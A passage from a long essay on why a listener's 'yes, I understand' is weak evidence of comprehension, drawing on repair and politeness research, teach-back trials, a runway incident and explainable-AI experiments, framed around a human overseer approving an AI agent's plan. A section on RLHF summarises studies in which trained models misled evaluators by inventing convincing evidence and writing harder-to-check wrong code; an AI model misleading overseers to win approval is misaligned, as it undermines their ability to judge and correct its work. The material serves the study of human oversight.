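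The authors also found a *preference for self-correction*. Speakers mostly correct themselves, and when listeners step in, they usually point to the problem and let the speaker fix it. For example, when a man says he likes "that waider over there", his friend evidently knows the right word but only asks "Wait-er?", and the man corrects himself: "Waitress, sorry." Listeners also tend to wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, before they say anything.

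When listeners ask for clarification, they nearly always do so in the turn right after the problem arises. This timing may matter in an explanation, because if the explainer moves straight on, a listener who waited politely has to go back to an earlier point, and perhaps admit that they have been nodding since then without following.

Schegloff and colleagues say that the preference for self-correction restricts listeners in correcting the speaker but leaves them free to ask for repair after any turn. They give no figures for how often listeners who need repair go without it.

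Some requests for repair are more useful than others. "Huh?" indicates only that something went wrong. "Who?" or "Where?" narrows down the problem, and so does repeating part of what the speaker said, as in "All the what?" The most specific request is a guess, such as "You mean Manhattan?" In one conversation, a listener asks increasingly specific questions, "Where?", "Columbia?" and "You mean Manhattan?", before learning that the speaker is talking about a university.

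A listener has to understand most of what they heard to ask for a specific clarification. Someone who can no longer follow an argument may only be able to say "huh?", and the explainer can't tell from that what to fix. The explainer may well repeat the whole thing, and the listener may still not understand it.

### What "mm hm" passes up

Listeners say "uh huh" and "mm hm" mostly to let a speaker continue, according to Schegloff's *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982). "Mm hm" has no fixed meaning of "I understand", but it sounds like understanding because the listener has passed up a chance to ask the speaker to repeat or explain something.

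"Mm hm" sounds like agreement because people often ask "what?" when they are about to disagree, so a listener who doesn't ask seems to have no objection. A speaker can therefore take "mm hm" as a sign that the listener has heard, understood and agreed. Schegloff points out that the listener may not have understood, and that someone who passes up one chance to ask can still ask later.

His analysis leaves out answers to yes-or-no questions, so it applies only to the first "um hmm" in the caffeine exchange. The student had just guessed wrong and heard the tutor say "right". The student could have asked what an interaction was, or why their answer was wrong, but let the tutor go on. By the time the tutor asked "Do you see what I'm saying?", the natural time to ask about the third score had passed.

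### What it costs to say "I don't understand"

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word *face* for the public self-image that people protect for themselves and for each other. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it in 1987, after comparing English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico. Some acts, such as criticising people or asking them for something, threaten somebody's face, and people soften these acts or avoid them. Brown and Levinson proposed that the threat grows with three things:

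weight of the act = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

These quantities have no units, so the sum is only a way of organising the idea. For a student talking to a tutor, the first two are fairly high, because the student and tutor barely know each other and the tutor is in charge. The third depends on the request. Asking a tutor to repeat a number is a small imposition, but asking them to repeat a ten-minute explanation is a large one. If the theory is right, people should find it harder to admit that they are lost the longer somebody has spent explaining.

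Saying "I don't understand" risks embarrassing both people, because it shows that the listener couldn't follow and suggests that the speaker explained badly. In one session, a tutor asked a muddled question about research methods, and the student replied, "What do you mean?" Although the student had not criticised anyone, the tutor immediately apologised and said, "I knew I was asking the wrong question."

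Tutors protect students' face in turn, and this can leave students more confused. One student wrongly said that an inferential statistic tells you about something that is going to happen. Researchers use them to generalise from a sample to a population. The tutor's reply began with "Also" and added another point, so the student had no way of knowing that the answer was wrong. If the student later claimed to understand, they were probably sincere.

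Person and colleagues mention a similar problem in a study of Swedish allergy doctors, who had to ask patients to undress. The doctors asked so indirectly that patients were unsure how much to take off, if anything.

These examples show how politeness could hide confusion, but not how often it does. Person and colleagues picked them from 83 research-methods sessions and 22 algebra sessions, and did not try to count polite strategies. They had the impression that tutors were more polite in research methods, perhaps because an algebra answer is either right or wrong. They also say that students typically hide what they don't know. This is plausible but hard to establish from a transcript, because a student who hides confusion well looks the same as one who isn't confused.

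Other evidence suggests that saving face can't explain most false yeses. The weaker physics students rarely said they were confused even when studying alone, and Glenberg's readers were just as confident when told that some texts were hard to understand. These people mistakenly thought they understood, so they had no confusion to hide. Politeness probably adds some false yeses, but examples alone can't show how many.

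### Saying yes to authority

Power is one of the three terms in Brown and Levinson's sum, and a large difference in power can make agreement almost worthless as evidence. The linguist Diana Eades has described *gratuitous concurrence* in Australian courts and police stations, where an Aboriginal witness or suspect may say yes to a question whether or not they agree with it or even understand it. An officer who takes these answers literally can get a confession the suspect never meant to make.

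In *R v Anunga* (1976), the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory gave police guidelines on questioning Aboriginal suspects. The court said officers should have the suspect explain the caution back to them, phrase by phrase, because reading it and asking "Do you understand that?" was not enough.

An Aboriginal suspect who said yes to a white police officer in 1976 may have been following their culture's manners, but they were also dealing with a stranger who had a great deal of power over them, possibly in their third or fourth language. Anyone in that position has good reasons to say whatever will end the interview soonest. People also overclaim when they are not in custody, as when nearly everyone at the English job centre said they understood the police caution.

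An overseer usually has more power than whoever is asking for approval, so deference should be less of a problem. But authority can make it embarrassing to ask questions, because people expect the person in charge of the databases to know what the nightly clean-up job does. After two years in the post, it is awkward to ask something a newcomer could ask without embarrassment, especially if colleagues can read the question.

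### Changing one word

If people sometimes give the answer a question leans towards, changing the question should change their answers, even when the facts stay the same. Doctors have tested this with patients' health concerns rather than their confusion. Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary-care visit, according to the review *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but an opening question like "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one.

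Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, worked with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. Patients filled in a survey before the visit, so the researchers knew what they had come to talk about. Once the patient had described the first problem, the doctor looked at them and asked one of two questions:

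- "Is there *anything* else you want to address in your visit today?"
- "Is there *something* else you want to address in your visit today?"

"Any" fits most naturally into negative statements, and "some" into positive ones. People say "I don't have any pain", but not "I have any pain". The researchers therefore expected questions with "anything" to encourage the answer no, and questions with "something" to encourage yes.

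Among patients who had more than one concern before the visit, 53% said yes when the doctor's question used "anything" and 90% said yes when it used "something". Some of those who did not say yes may have raised everything before the doctor asked, but that should have been about equally common in both groups. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, a summary of the trial, reports that "something" eliminated more than three-quarters of unmet concerns, while "anything" did about as well as not asking. Neither question made visits longer.

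A later British trial found no such difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 GPs and 320 patients. The GPs either asked about "any other concerns", asked about "some other concerns", or consulted as usual. Patients raised about the same number of concerns in all three groups.

But these patients had few unspoken concerns for a better question to bring out. Only nine of the 252 who gave complete answers (under 4%) left without mentioning everything they had planned to. In about half of the consultations without a scripted question, patients brought up another concern on their own. "Are there some other concerns?" also sounds slightly odd in English, more so than "Is there something else?" Leydon and colleagues were mainly testing whether a larger trial was feasible, and they suggest that the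 timing of the question may matter more than its exact wording. The American result is still the best evidence that wording changes answers, but it comes from 20 volunteer doctors and may not hold where patients already speak up.

Explainers often finish with "Any questions?", which invites a "no", as the doctors' "anything" did. "Do you understand?" invites a "yes", and either answer lets the explainer stop. Rewording these questions might help listeners who know what they want to ask, but it is unclear how much, because patients want to talk about their second concern, whereas people who are lost may prefer to keep quiet about it. Neither trial measured that.

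### Letting it pass

Keeping quiet can also be sensible. In *The Discursive Accomplishment of Normality* (1996), Alan Firth studied business calls between Danish exporters and their foreign customers in English, which was neither side's first language. When a word was unclear, the listener often carried on as if nothing was wrong, which Firth called *letting it pass*. The listener assumes that the word will become clear later or turn out not to matter, and is often right.

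In the best-known example, a customer tells a Danish cheese exporter that he doesn't want the order because the cheese is "blowing" in customs. The exporter says he sees. When the customer asks what they should do about the blowing, the exporter has to admit that he doesn't know what the word means. He guesses that the cheese might be too big. The customer explains that it is fermenting in the cool rooms, and the exporter then understands that it has gone off.

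The exporter said "I see" when he did not understand, and he probably knew he didn't. This did no harm because he could not answer the customer's next question without knowing what "blowing" meant.

An overseer might let something pass in the same way. Suppose the agent writes that the clean-up job "enforces the retention schedule", and the overseer doesn't know what the schedule is. They read on, reasonably expecting the rest of the message to explain it. But the agent ends by asking whether to go ahead, and the overseer can say yes without finding out that the schedule covers customer data the company has promised to delete.

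### People ask for repair all the time

Politeness does not generally stop people from admitting trouble understanding, since they often ask for repair in conversation. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) examined recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families and found that listeners asked for repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

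In every language, people had the same three ways to ask for repair: an open request like "huh?", a question about a particular part ("who?"), or a guess for the speaker to confirm. They tended to choose the most specific one they could. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, had earlier compared conversations in three Tai dialects with the English recordings and reported that repair worked identically. So the ability to ask for repair doesn't seem to be limited to a few unusually frank cultures.

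By comparison, the Memphis students said no about twice an hour when asked whether they understood. The two rates measure different things. The 43 requests came from everyone in a conversation, usually among people who knew each other, and the students could also ask for help in other ways. Still, the gap needs some explanation.

Perhaps people readily ask about a word they misheard or a name they can't place, but are much less willing to admit that they can't follow an argument. Missing a word doesn't reflect on anyone's intelligence, since the room might be noisy or the speaker might have mumbled. It is more embarrassing to be unable to follow an argument that the speaker obviously thinks is clear.

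The examples in Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's paper fit this idea, since nearly all the listeners who ask for repair ask about a word, a person, a place or a time. But the recordings are mostly of ordinary chat, which contains few arguments to get lost in, so the pattern would look much the same even if people were willing to admit that they couldn't follow an argument.

The tutoring transcripts include a counterexample, a student who admitted missing the point, though only after first saying yes. The tutor was teaching the four types of measurement scale (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio), whose initials spell *noir*, the French word for black. She told the student to remember them that way but forgot to say that the letters were initials. The student said "Well, yeah, yeah", but when the tutor repeated the tip, the student asked what black had to do with nominal. Being able to identify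 exactly what was missing may have helped the student speak up.

Another explanation doesn't involve embarrassment. Schegloff and colleagues describe requests for repair as a way to remove obstacles to the listener's next reply. If someone asks "Where did you play basketball?" and you don't catch "where", you can't answer, so you have to ask. If someone explains why a cheese order has gone wrong and you don't follow, you can still say "I see". On this account, even listeners who felt no embarrassment would ask about misheard words more often than about arguments they didn't follow, because failing to follow an argument seldom stops them from replying.

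Deciding between the two explanations would require listeners to report privately each time they missed a word, lost track of who or what the speaker meant, or couldn't follow the reasoning. Researchers could then compare how often listeners mentioned each kind of problem aloud, both when they had to understand the part they missed in order to reply and when a yes was enough. None of these studies did that, so it is plausible but untested that people admit mishearing more readily than failing to follow an argument.

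The best remedy for the overseer depends on which explanation matters more. If embarrassment is the main problem, letting them ask about the retention schedule in private would help. If the main problem is that they can say "go ahead" without knowing the schedule, privacy would make little difference, and an overseer with forty requests waiting would approve this one just as quickly.

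## Is assent better or worse evidence when an AI does the explaining?

An overseer who doesn't know what the retention schedule covers could ask the agent repeatedly, and it would not get tired of answering. People may therefore be more honest about their confusion with an AI. But the agent also writes fluent, confident text, and its developers may have trained it on the kind of text people approve of, so people might say "makes sense" more readily.

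Most of the evidence comes from research on explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people why an AI system made a decision, such as turning down a loan. In several experiments, people rated their understanding of such an explanation and then took a test. The experiments below show that assent to an AI's explanation is weak evidence of comprehension. They can't directly show whether it is better or worse evidence than assent to a human's explanation, because none of them had a human give the same explanation.

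### Predicting what the AI will do

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 adults, all with degrees, wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. On each curve, a heatmap (a coloured overlay) marked the part that had determined its class. The curve belonged to Class A if that part was a peak and to Class B if it was a valley, but nobody told the participants this rule. Each curve also had other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look.

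Participants practised on 20 curves, guessing the class of each and then seeing the AI's answer. They then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new curves without feedback, a kind of test called *forward simulation*. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

The researchers made up both the curves and the decisions instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation for every curve and could make the heatmap wrong by an exact amount. They randomly assigned participants to see heatmaps that lay entirely on the correct part of the curve, or heatmaps shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was correct.

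| Share of the marked area that was right | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given the two worst heatmaps did little better than chance, and nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Yet 40% of those with the 70% heatmaps and 37% of those with the 55% heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps.

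Across all four groups, most of the participants who were wrong (126 people) named a pattern that was not the rule, such as the overall trend of the curve. They were more like the overseer who has confused the clean-up job with the backups than the one who has no idea which job the agent means.

Even a fully correct heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw one, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. Yet 30 of the 51 (59%) claimed to understand the AI, so at least seven of them predicted fewer than 16 decisions correctly.

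Participants also rated other qualities of the explanations, such as completeness. Averaged across the four groups, none of the ratings had a correlation with accuracy above .24. The correlations ranged from .28 to .43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but were mostly near zero otherwise. Ratings from the 23 participants who predicted accurately correlated somewhat with their scores (.21 to .33), while ratings from the other 28 hardly did (−.15 to .10).

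That last comparison is rough, because the groups are small and the researchers formed them using the scores themselves. If it holds up, it is a problem for an agent that relies on ratings, because the ratings were somewhat informative when the explanation was right and the person had mostly understood it, but told the agent almost nothing when something had gone wrong.

Only 12 of the 23 accurate predictors could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to match the shape under the heatmap to a class without putting the link into words. They also had no sentences from the explainer to rearrange, because the explanation was a heatmap.

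The gap between these false claims, at just under 40%, and the 96% or more among people who heard the police caution doesn't show that people are franker with machines. The participants here answered on an anonymous five-point scale, which let them choose the middle, after a puzzle that many must have found baffling. Those conditions could explain the whole difference.

### Confident until the marks come back

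In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap with a real model, which predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. They adapted the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used for zippers. Participants explored a table of loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. They rated their understanding out of seven, then rated it again after each of three steps: writing an explanation of how the model worked, answering eight questions about what it would predict, and seeing their results.

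The researchers ran the study with 107 people online and 40 people supervised by a moderator over video call. The online group got an average of 2.66 questions right and the supervised group 2.85, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

The online group's ratings show how little people learned about themselves from doing badly:

| When they rated their understanding | Average rating out of 7 |
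|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 |

By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations. The marks probably caused most of the fall. People sometimes lower a rating just because they have to give it again, but two repeats had hardly any effect here.

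Six of the questions asked for the predicted risk in bands of 20 percentage points, and even choosing the neighbouring band counted as wrong. Participants missed by only about one band on average, so they had learned something. But they evidently thought they had learned more, and they still thought so after answering eight questions without feedback.

### Fluent text

An agent's message comes in sentences rather than heatmaps or coloured tables. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested the effect of adding sentences to charts. They showed 128 people seven charts explaining an AI system's decisions, once without text and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who had seen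 the fewest such charts before gained the most.

This study had people rate their understanding but never tested it. The text may well have taught them something, since a dense chart is hard to read without help, but it also gave them reasons to be impressed. In the text on a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works.

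Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attribute nearly all of the rise in trust to the rise in felt understanding. If they are right, making people feel they understand is enough to make them trust a prediction, whether or not they do. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so one good impression could have raised both ratings.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave 125 people with a high-school education very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote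 afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What came with the answer | Said it helped them understand how the AI got there | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

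People most often said they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read the one-sided argument. But the model that wrote the argument had been given the answer rather than producing it, so readers who thought they knew how the AI had reached it were mostly wrong, however sound the argument was.

People also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are persuasive without being informative, which slightly overstates their result. Compared with seeing no explanation, the argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people judged slightly better with it. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance, and even the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided versions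 might be.

A comparison among the people who read the raw reasoning is more worrying. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People in this group who said the reasoning helped them understand seem to have meant something closer to being convinced, and an overseer who says an explanation "makes sense" could mean the same.

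### Training on approval

AI explanations may be unusually convincing because of how the models are trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Usually a second model learns to imitate the raters and does most of the scoring. If raters like explanations that seem clear, training will favour them, including those that leave readers mistaken.

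In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge each answer in three minutes or each program in ten. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People accepted 30% of wrong programs before the training and 48% after it. Acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring method and from 47% to 70% with another.

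The evaluators' comments suggested how this happened. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including plausible statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

These figures now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of exploitation. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original results are therefore best read as showing what a badly flawed reward can do, and are weak evidence of how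 often ordinary training has the same effect.

Later work points in the same direction but doesn't establish how large the effect is in current models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when people's preferences push a model towards uncritical agreement.

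In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs, and misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, rose substantially. They reduced it by guiding the models' choice of strategy, starting from a better-prepared model, and changing the reward to account for how the model persuaded. These changes also made the models more persuasive. Developers can build an agent that both explains well and is honest, but they have to reward more than the listener's reaction.

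None of these studies tested whether the people who approved had understood, so applying the results to assent requires a further inference. Nearly everyone who understands an explanation already says yes when asked. If training leads more people to say yes to an explanation without helping anyone understand it, nearly all the additional yeses must come from people who don't understand it, which makes each yes weaker evidence. Training might also make explanations clearer, and then more of the people who say yes would be right. A developer who measures only approval can't tell which has happened.

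### Embarrassment in front of a machine

On Brown and Levinson's account of politeness, admitting confusion to an AI should be easy. The agent has no power over the overseer, and repeating an explanation takes it almost no effort, so asking it to do so is barely an imposition. The overseer also has no need to protect its feelings by pretending it explained well.

This could make assent stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose again that 90% of listeners who understand say yes, and so do 80% of those who don't. If a quarter of those false yeses come from people hiding their confusion, and all of them would admit it to an AI, the 80% falls to 60%. A yes would then raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 60%, instead of to 53%.

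However, the experiments suggest that many people falsely claim to understand even without an audience. In Baer and colleagues' online survey, nobody was watching, but over a third of participants with the worst heatmaps still said they understood. Chromik and colleagues' online participants were also unobserved, yet they rated their understanding slightly higher than the supervised group did (4.75 against 4.60). After writing out their explanation, 25% of the online group lowered their rating, compared with 48% of those who had a moderator on the call.

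The supervised and online groups differed in more than supervision, so comparing them doesn't show that a human audience makes people more honest. The supervised group came from a university mailing list and the online group from a crowdsourcing site. The supervised group also spent about eleven minutes writing their explanations, compared with seven for the online group, and may have discovered more gaps because they worked harder. Still, the online group was no more modest despite answering in private, as we would expect if most of them sincerely believed they understood.

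To isolate the effect of embarrassment, researchers would have to give everyone the same explanation, tell half of them that it came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI, and let both groups ask for help. They would also need private reports of who was lost, to count how many kept quiet. The AI's advantage might be large for people who know they are confused. It might shrink in a workplace where colleagues and managers can read a log of the overseer's questions, because other people would still see who asked for help.

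### Asking again

An AI's patience helps only if further answers correct the misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no machine-learning training, using charts that explained why an AI had given a credit-card applicant a low score. One chart had a curve for each fact about the applicant, showing how the score would change if only that fact changed.

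All nine used these curves to decide which facts had mattered most to the current score, but the chart doesn't contain that information. One person, for example, chose the on-time payment rate because it had the steepest curve. A steep curve means that the score would change a lot if the payment rate changed, but the applicant's present rate may have contributed little to the current score.

The participants then got a chatbot that could answer questions by producing the right chart. Some kept their misreadings anyway. One participant read a chart that ranked the facts by importance but insisted on using the curves instead, because they also showed what would happen after a change. The chatbot had answered correctly but never mentioned that the curves couldn't answer the question.

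*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) found that language models less often took steps to establish common ground than people did, such as asking clarifying questions, and mostly wrote as if they already had it. Training on people's preferences made this worse. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) found that models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures may not fit the agents of late 2026. Human tutors are also a low standard for comparison, since they kept asking "Do you understand?"

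Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the chart on the screen can answer each question. If someone looking at the curves asks which fact matters most, the chatbot explains why the curves don't show this, then supplies a chart that does. In an online experiment with 316 people, some used this chatbot, some used a version that explained the chart's limits but didn't supply another chart, and some had only a chart and a short note. Everyone then took a test, without help, on two new applicants. For six of the ten questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

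Among people who studied the curves, those with no chatbot recognised 16% of the unanswerable questions. The chatbot that only explained the limits raised this to 34%, and the full version to 61%. Among those who studied a chart of how much each fact contributed to the score, the figures were 29%, 50% and 66%. Chatbot users also did better on the questions that had answers, so picking "cannot tell" more often can't fully explain their improvement.

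The group that spotted one in six unanswerable questions and the group that spotted three in five did not differ significantly in how easy they said the explanation was to understand. An agent that asked "was that clear?" would have had no sign that one group understood the chart far better.

The chatbot could help only because people talked to it, and the researchers required them to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, ten in total, before they could go on. On average, participants asked between 11 and 12. Nobody requires an overseer to ask an AI agent any questions, and one with forty requests waiting may ask none, however many the agent would answer.

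When the overseer does ask a question, it may show that they have misunderstood. Suppose they read the plan to switch off the clean-up job and reply, "Fine, how long does tonight's run usually take?" The agent could truthfully answer "about ten minutes", and the overseer would still think they had approved skipping one night. Or it could notice the word "tonight's" and point out that the job will stay off until someone turns it back on.

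## Which responses are better evidence than a yes?

An agent can ask the overseer for a response that would show what they have understood, instead of waiting for them to let slip a word like "tonight's". Five such checks, roughly from least to most demanding, are a specific question, a read-back (repeating the message exactly), a teach-back, a prediction about a new case, and an oral examination without help from AI.

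To compare the responses, suppose the overseer thinks the nightly clean-up job copies the database and overwrites the oldest copy. The agent's message seems to fit this belief, because overwriting an old copy could destroy records that the auditors want. The job actually makes no copies and deletes old records from the database itself.

| Check | Request | Overseer who understands | Overseer who thinks the job makes backups |
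|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | "What will happen to old records while the job is off?" | "They'll pile up in the database." | "Nothing. We just won't get new copies." |
| Read-back | "Please repeat the change you're approving." | "Switch off the nightly clean-up job." | "Switch off the nightly clean-up job." |
| Teach-back | "Could you put the plan in your own words?" | "You're stopping the deletions so the auditors can find their records." | "You're stopping the backups so they don't overwrite the old ones." |
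| Prediction | "If the job stayed off for three months, what would go wrong?" | "Storage would fill up, and we'd be keeping data we should have deleted." | "If the server failed, we'd lose three months of work." |
| Oral examination | "How does the job choose what to delete? Can you show me?" | "It follows the retention schedule. Here are the settings." | "It drops the oldest copy. I'm not sure where it keeps them." |

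In the table, the mistaken overseer passes only the read-back. With vaguer answers, they could pass some of the other checks too.

### A question they could get wrong

Asking the overseer what will happen to the old records makes them use their own idea of what the job does, so an answer like "we just won't get new copies" shows the mistake. In the Memphis tutoring sessions, the quality of students' answers to questions like this correlated with their exam results, whereas saying yes when asked if they understood did not.

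Specific questions uncover a lot of misunderstanding in hospitals. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, questioned 239 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. Right after the doctor's explanation, a researcher asked what had caused their complaints, what the treatment was, what follow-up appointments they had, and which symptoms should bring them back to a doctor. Almost half (49%) had an incomplete understanding of at least one of these. They did worst on the symptoms. Of the patients whose doctor had covered that topic, 41% did not fully know when to come back.

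A right answer shows only that the listener knows that one thing. If the agent asks whether the auditors will still have their records tomorrow, an overseer who thinks the job makes backups will correctly say yes. Even the question in the table can fail, because "they'll still be there" is true either way. A question reveals the overseer's mistake only if the mistake leads to a different answer, so the agent has to anticipate the mistake. The agent may never realize that anyone could confuse this job with the backups.

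The agent can also spoil a question by including the answer. Asking "You know the old records will pile up, right?" only invites another yes.

A specific question takes seconds and sounds like ordinary talk between colleagues, so it causes the overseer little embarrassment unless they answer incorrectly. People who explain things for a living still tend to ask less demanding questions. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but most did this by asking whether participants had questions.

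### Repeating it exactly

Pilots read back air traffic controllers' instructions so controllers can catch anything the crew misheard. *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which a correct read-back did not prevent a dangerous mistake.

On the evening of 13 January 2023, an American Airlines crew at New York's John F. Kennedy airport was taxiing to runway 4L for take-off. The ground controller told them to cross a different runway, 31L, at taxiway K, and the first officer read the instruction back correctly. About four minutes later, the captain missed the turn onto taxiway K and crossed 4L, where a Delta plane had just started its take-off. Another controller cancelled the take-off in time, and nobody was hurt.

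The ground controller saw the American plane swing left near the turn but took this for the start of a wide right turn. The crew had read back their instructions correctly, so the controller expected them to follow the route.

The crew may well have understood the instruction when they repeated it. The NTSB blames distraction. The captain and first officer were discussing take-off figures as they approached taxiway K, and the captain forgot to turn. But a crew that had misunderstood the route could have repeated the same words, and the controller would have had no way to tell. The read-back confirmed that the crew had received the instruction, but not that they knew where to go.

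After the incident, the NTSB recommended that crews also say aloud the number on the runway sign before they cross. A crew about to cross the wrong runway would then have to say "4L", because they would be reading the sign in front of them, not repeating the instruction.

Read-backs take a few seconds and don't embarrass pilots, because every pilot has to give them. If the company had two clean-up jobs with similar names, repeating the name would catch a mix-up between them, but not the mistaken belief that the job makes backups.

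### Explaining it back

The systematic review *Teach-back* defines the method as a loop in which the educator explains something, the learner explains it back or demonstrates it, and the educator clears up any misunderstanding and checks again.

Because of that last step, teach-back is a way of teaching as well as a test. Most trials measure whether patients understand more after it. It would be more useful for an agent to know how often someone gives a good teach-back without having understood. None of the studies below reports this, so they don't provide a likelihood ratio.

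After questioning their first 239 patients, Mahajan and colleagues trained the department's nurses in teach-back. The nurses asked the next 244 patients to restate the same four topics and explained again, in different words, whatever a patient could not restate. The researcher then asked the usual questions and repeated them by phone two to four days later.

| Patients with an incomplete understanding | Standard discharge | With teach-back |
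|---|---|---|
| Of at least one topic, on leaving | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Of at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| Of when to come back, on leaving | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| Of when to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

The results collected as patients left make teach-back look better than it is, because the teach-back patients had just rehearsed the answers with a nurse. The phone results are a fairer comparison, since by then both groups had answered the researcher's questions once, and a gap of 19 percentage points remained. However, the researchers did not randomise patients, and they knew who had received teach-back.

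Doctors mentioned the symptoms that should bring a patient back in only 63% of the conversations, and the researcher skipped the question about those symptoms when the doctor hadn't mentioned them. A teach-back also doesn't reveal what the speaker left out, because listeners can only restate what they were told. An overseer could restate the agent's whole message and still not know about the customer data if the message didn't mention it.

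Randomised trials of teach-back have had more mixed results for comprehension. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents measured children's medicine more accurately. But teach-back was often combined with pictograms, simpler leaflets or better syringes, which may explain much of the improvement. One trial tested the effect of teach-back more directly by showing parents how much fluoride toothpaste to use, with or without teach-back. It found no significant difference in the amount they then put on the brush.

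Şenol and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in adults that found teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge, although patients became more confident and followed health advice better. But *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge among the outcomes that improved most consistently, and in one programme the improvement was still present after 90 days. Teach-back probably helps people learn, but how much seems to depend on the subject and on what else they receive.

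*Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies of teach-back and reports that patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied.

Morony, Weir and colleagues (2018), in *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, randomly decided when 15 nurses on an Australian pregnancy and parenting helpline would learn teach-back, and surveyed 637 callers about a week after their calls. Overall, teach-back had no independent effect on whether callers felt they had enough information. But the odds that a nurse gave a caller's understanding the top rating were about 2.6 times as high with teach-back. Nobody tested the callers' understanding, so the nurses could have been right, but tutors' poor record at judging their pupils is a reason for caution.

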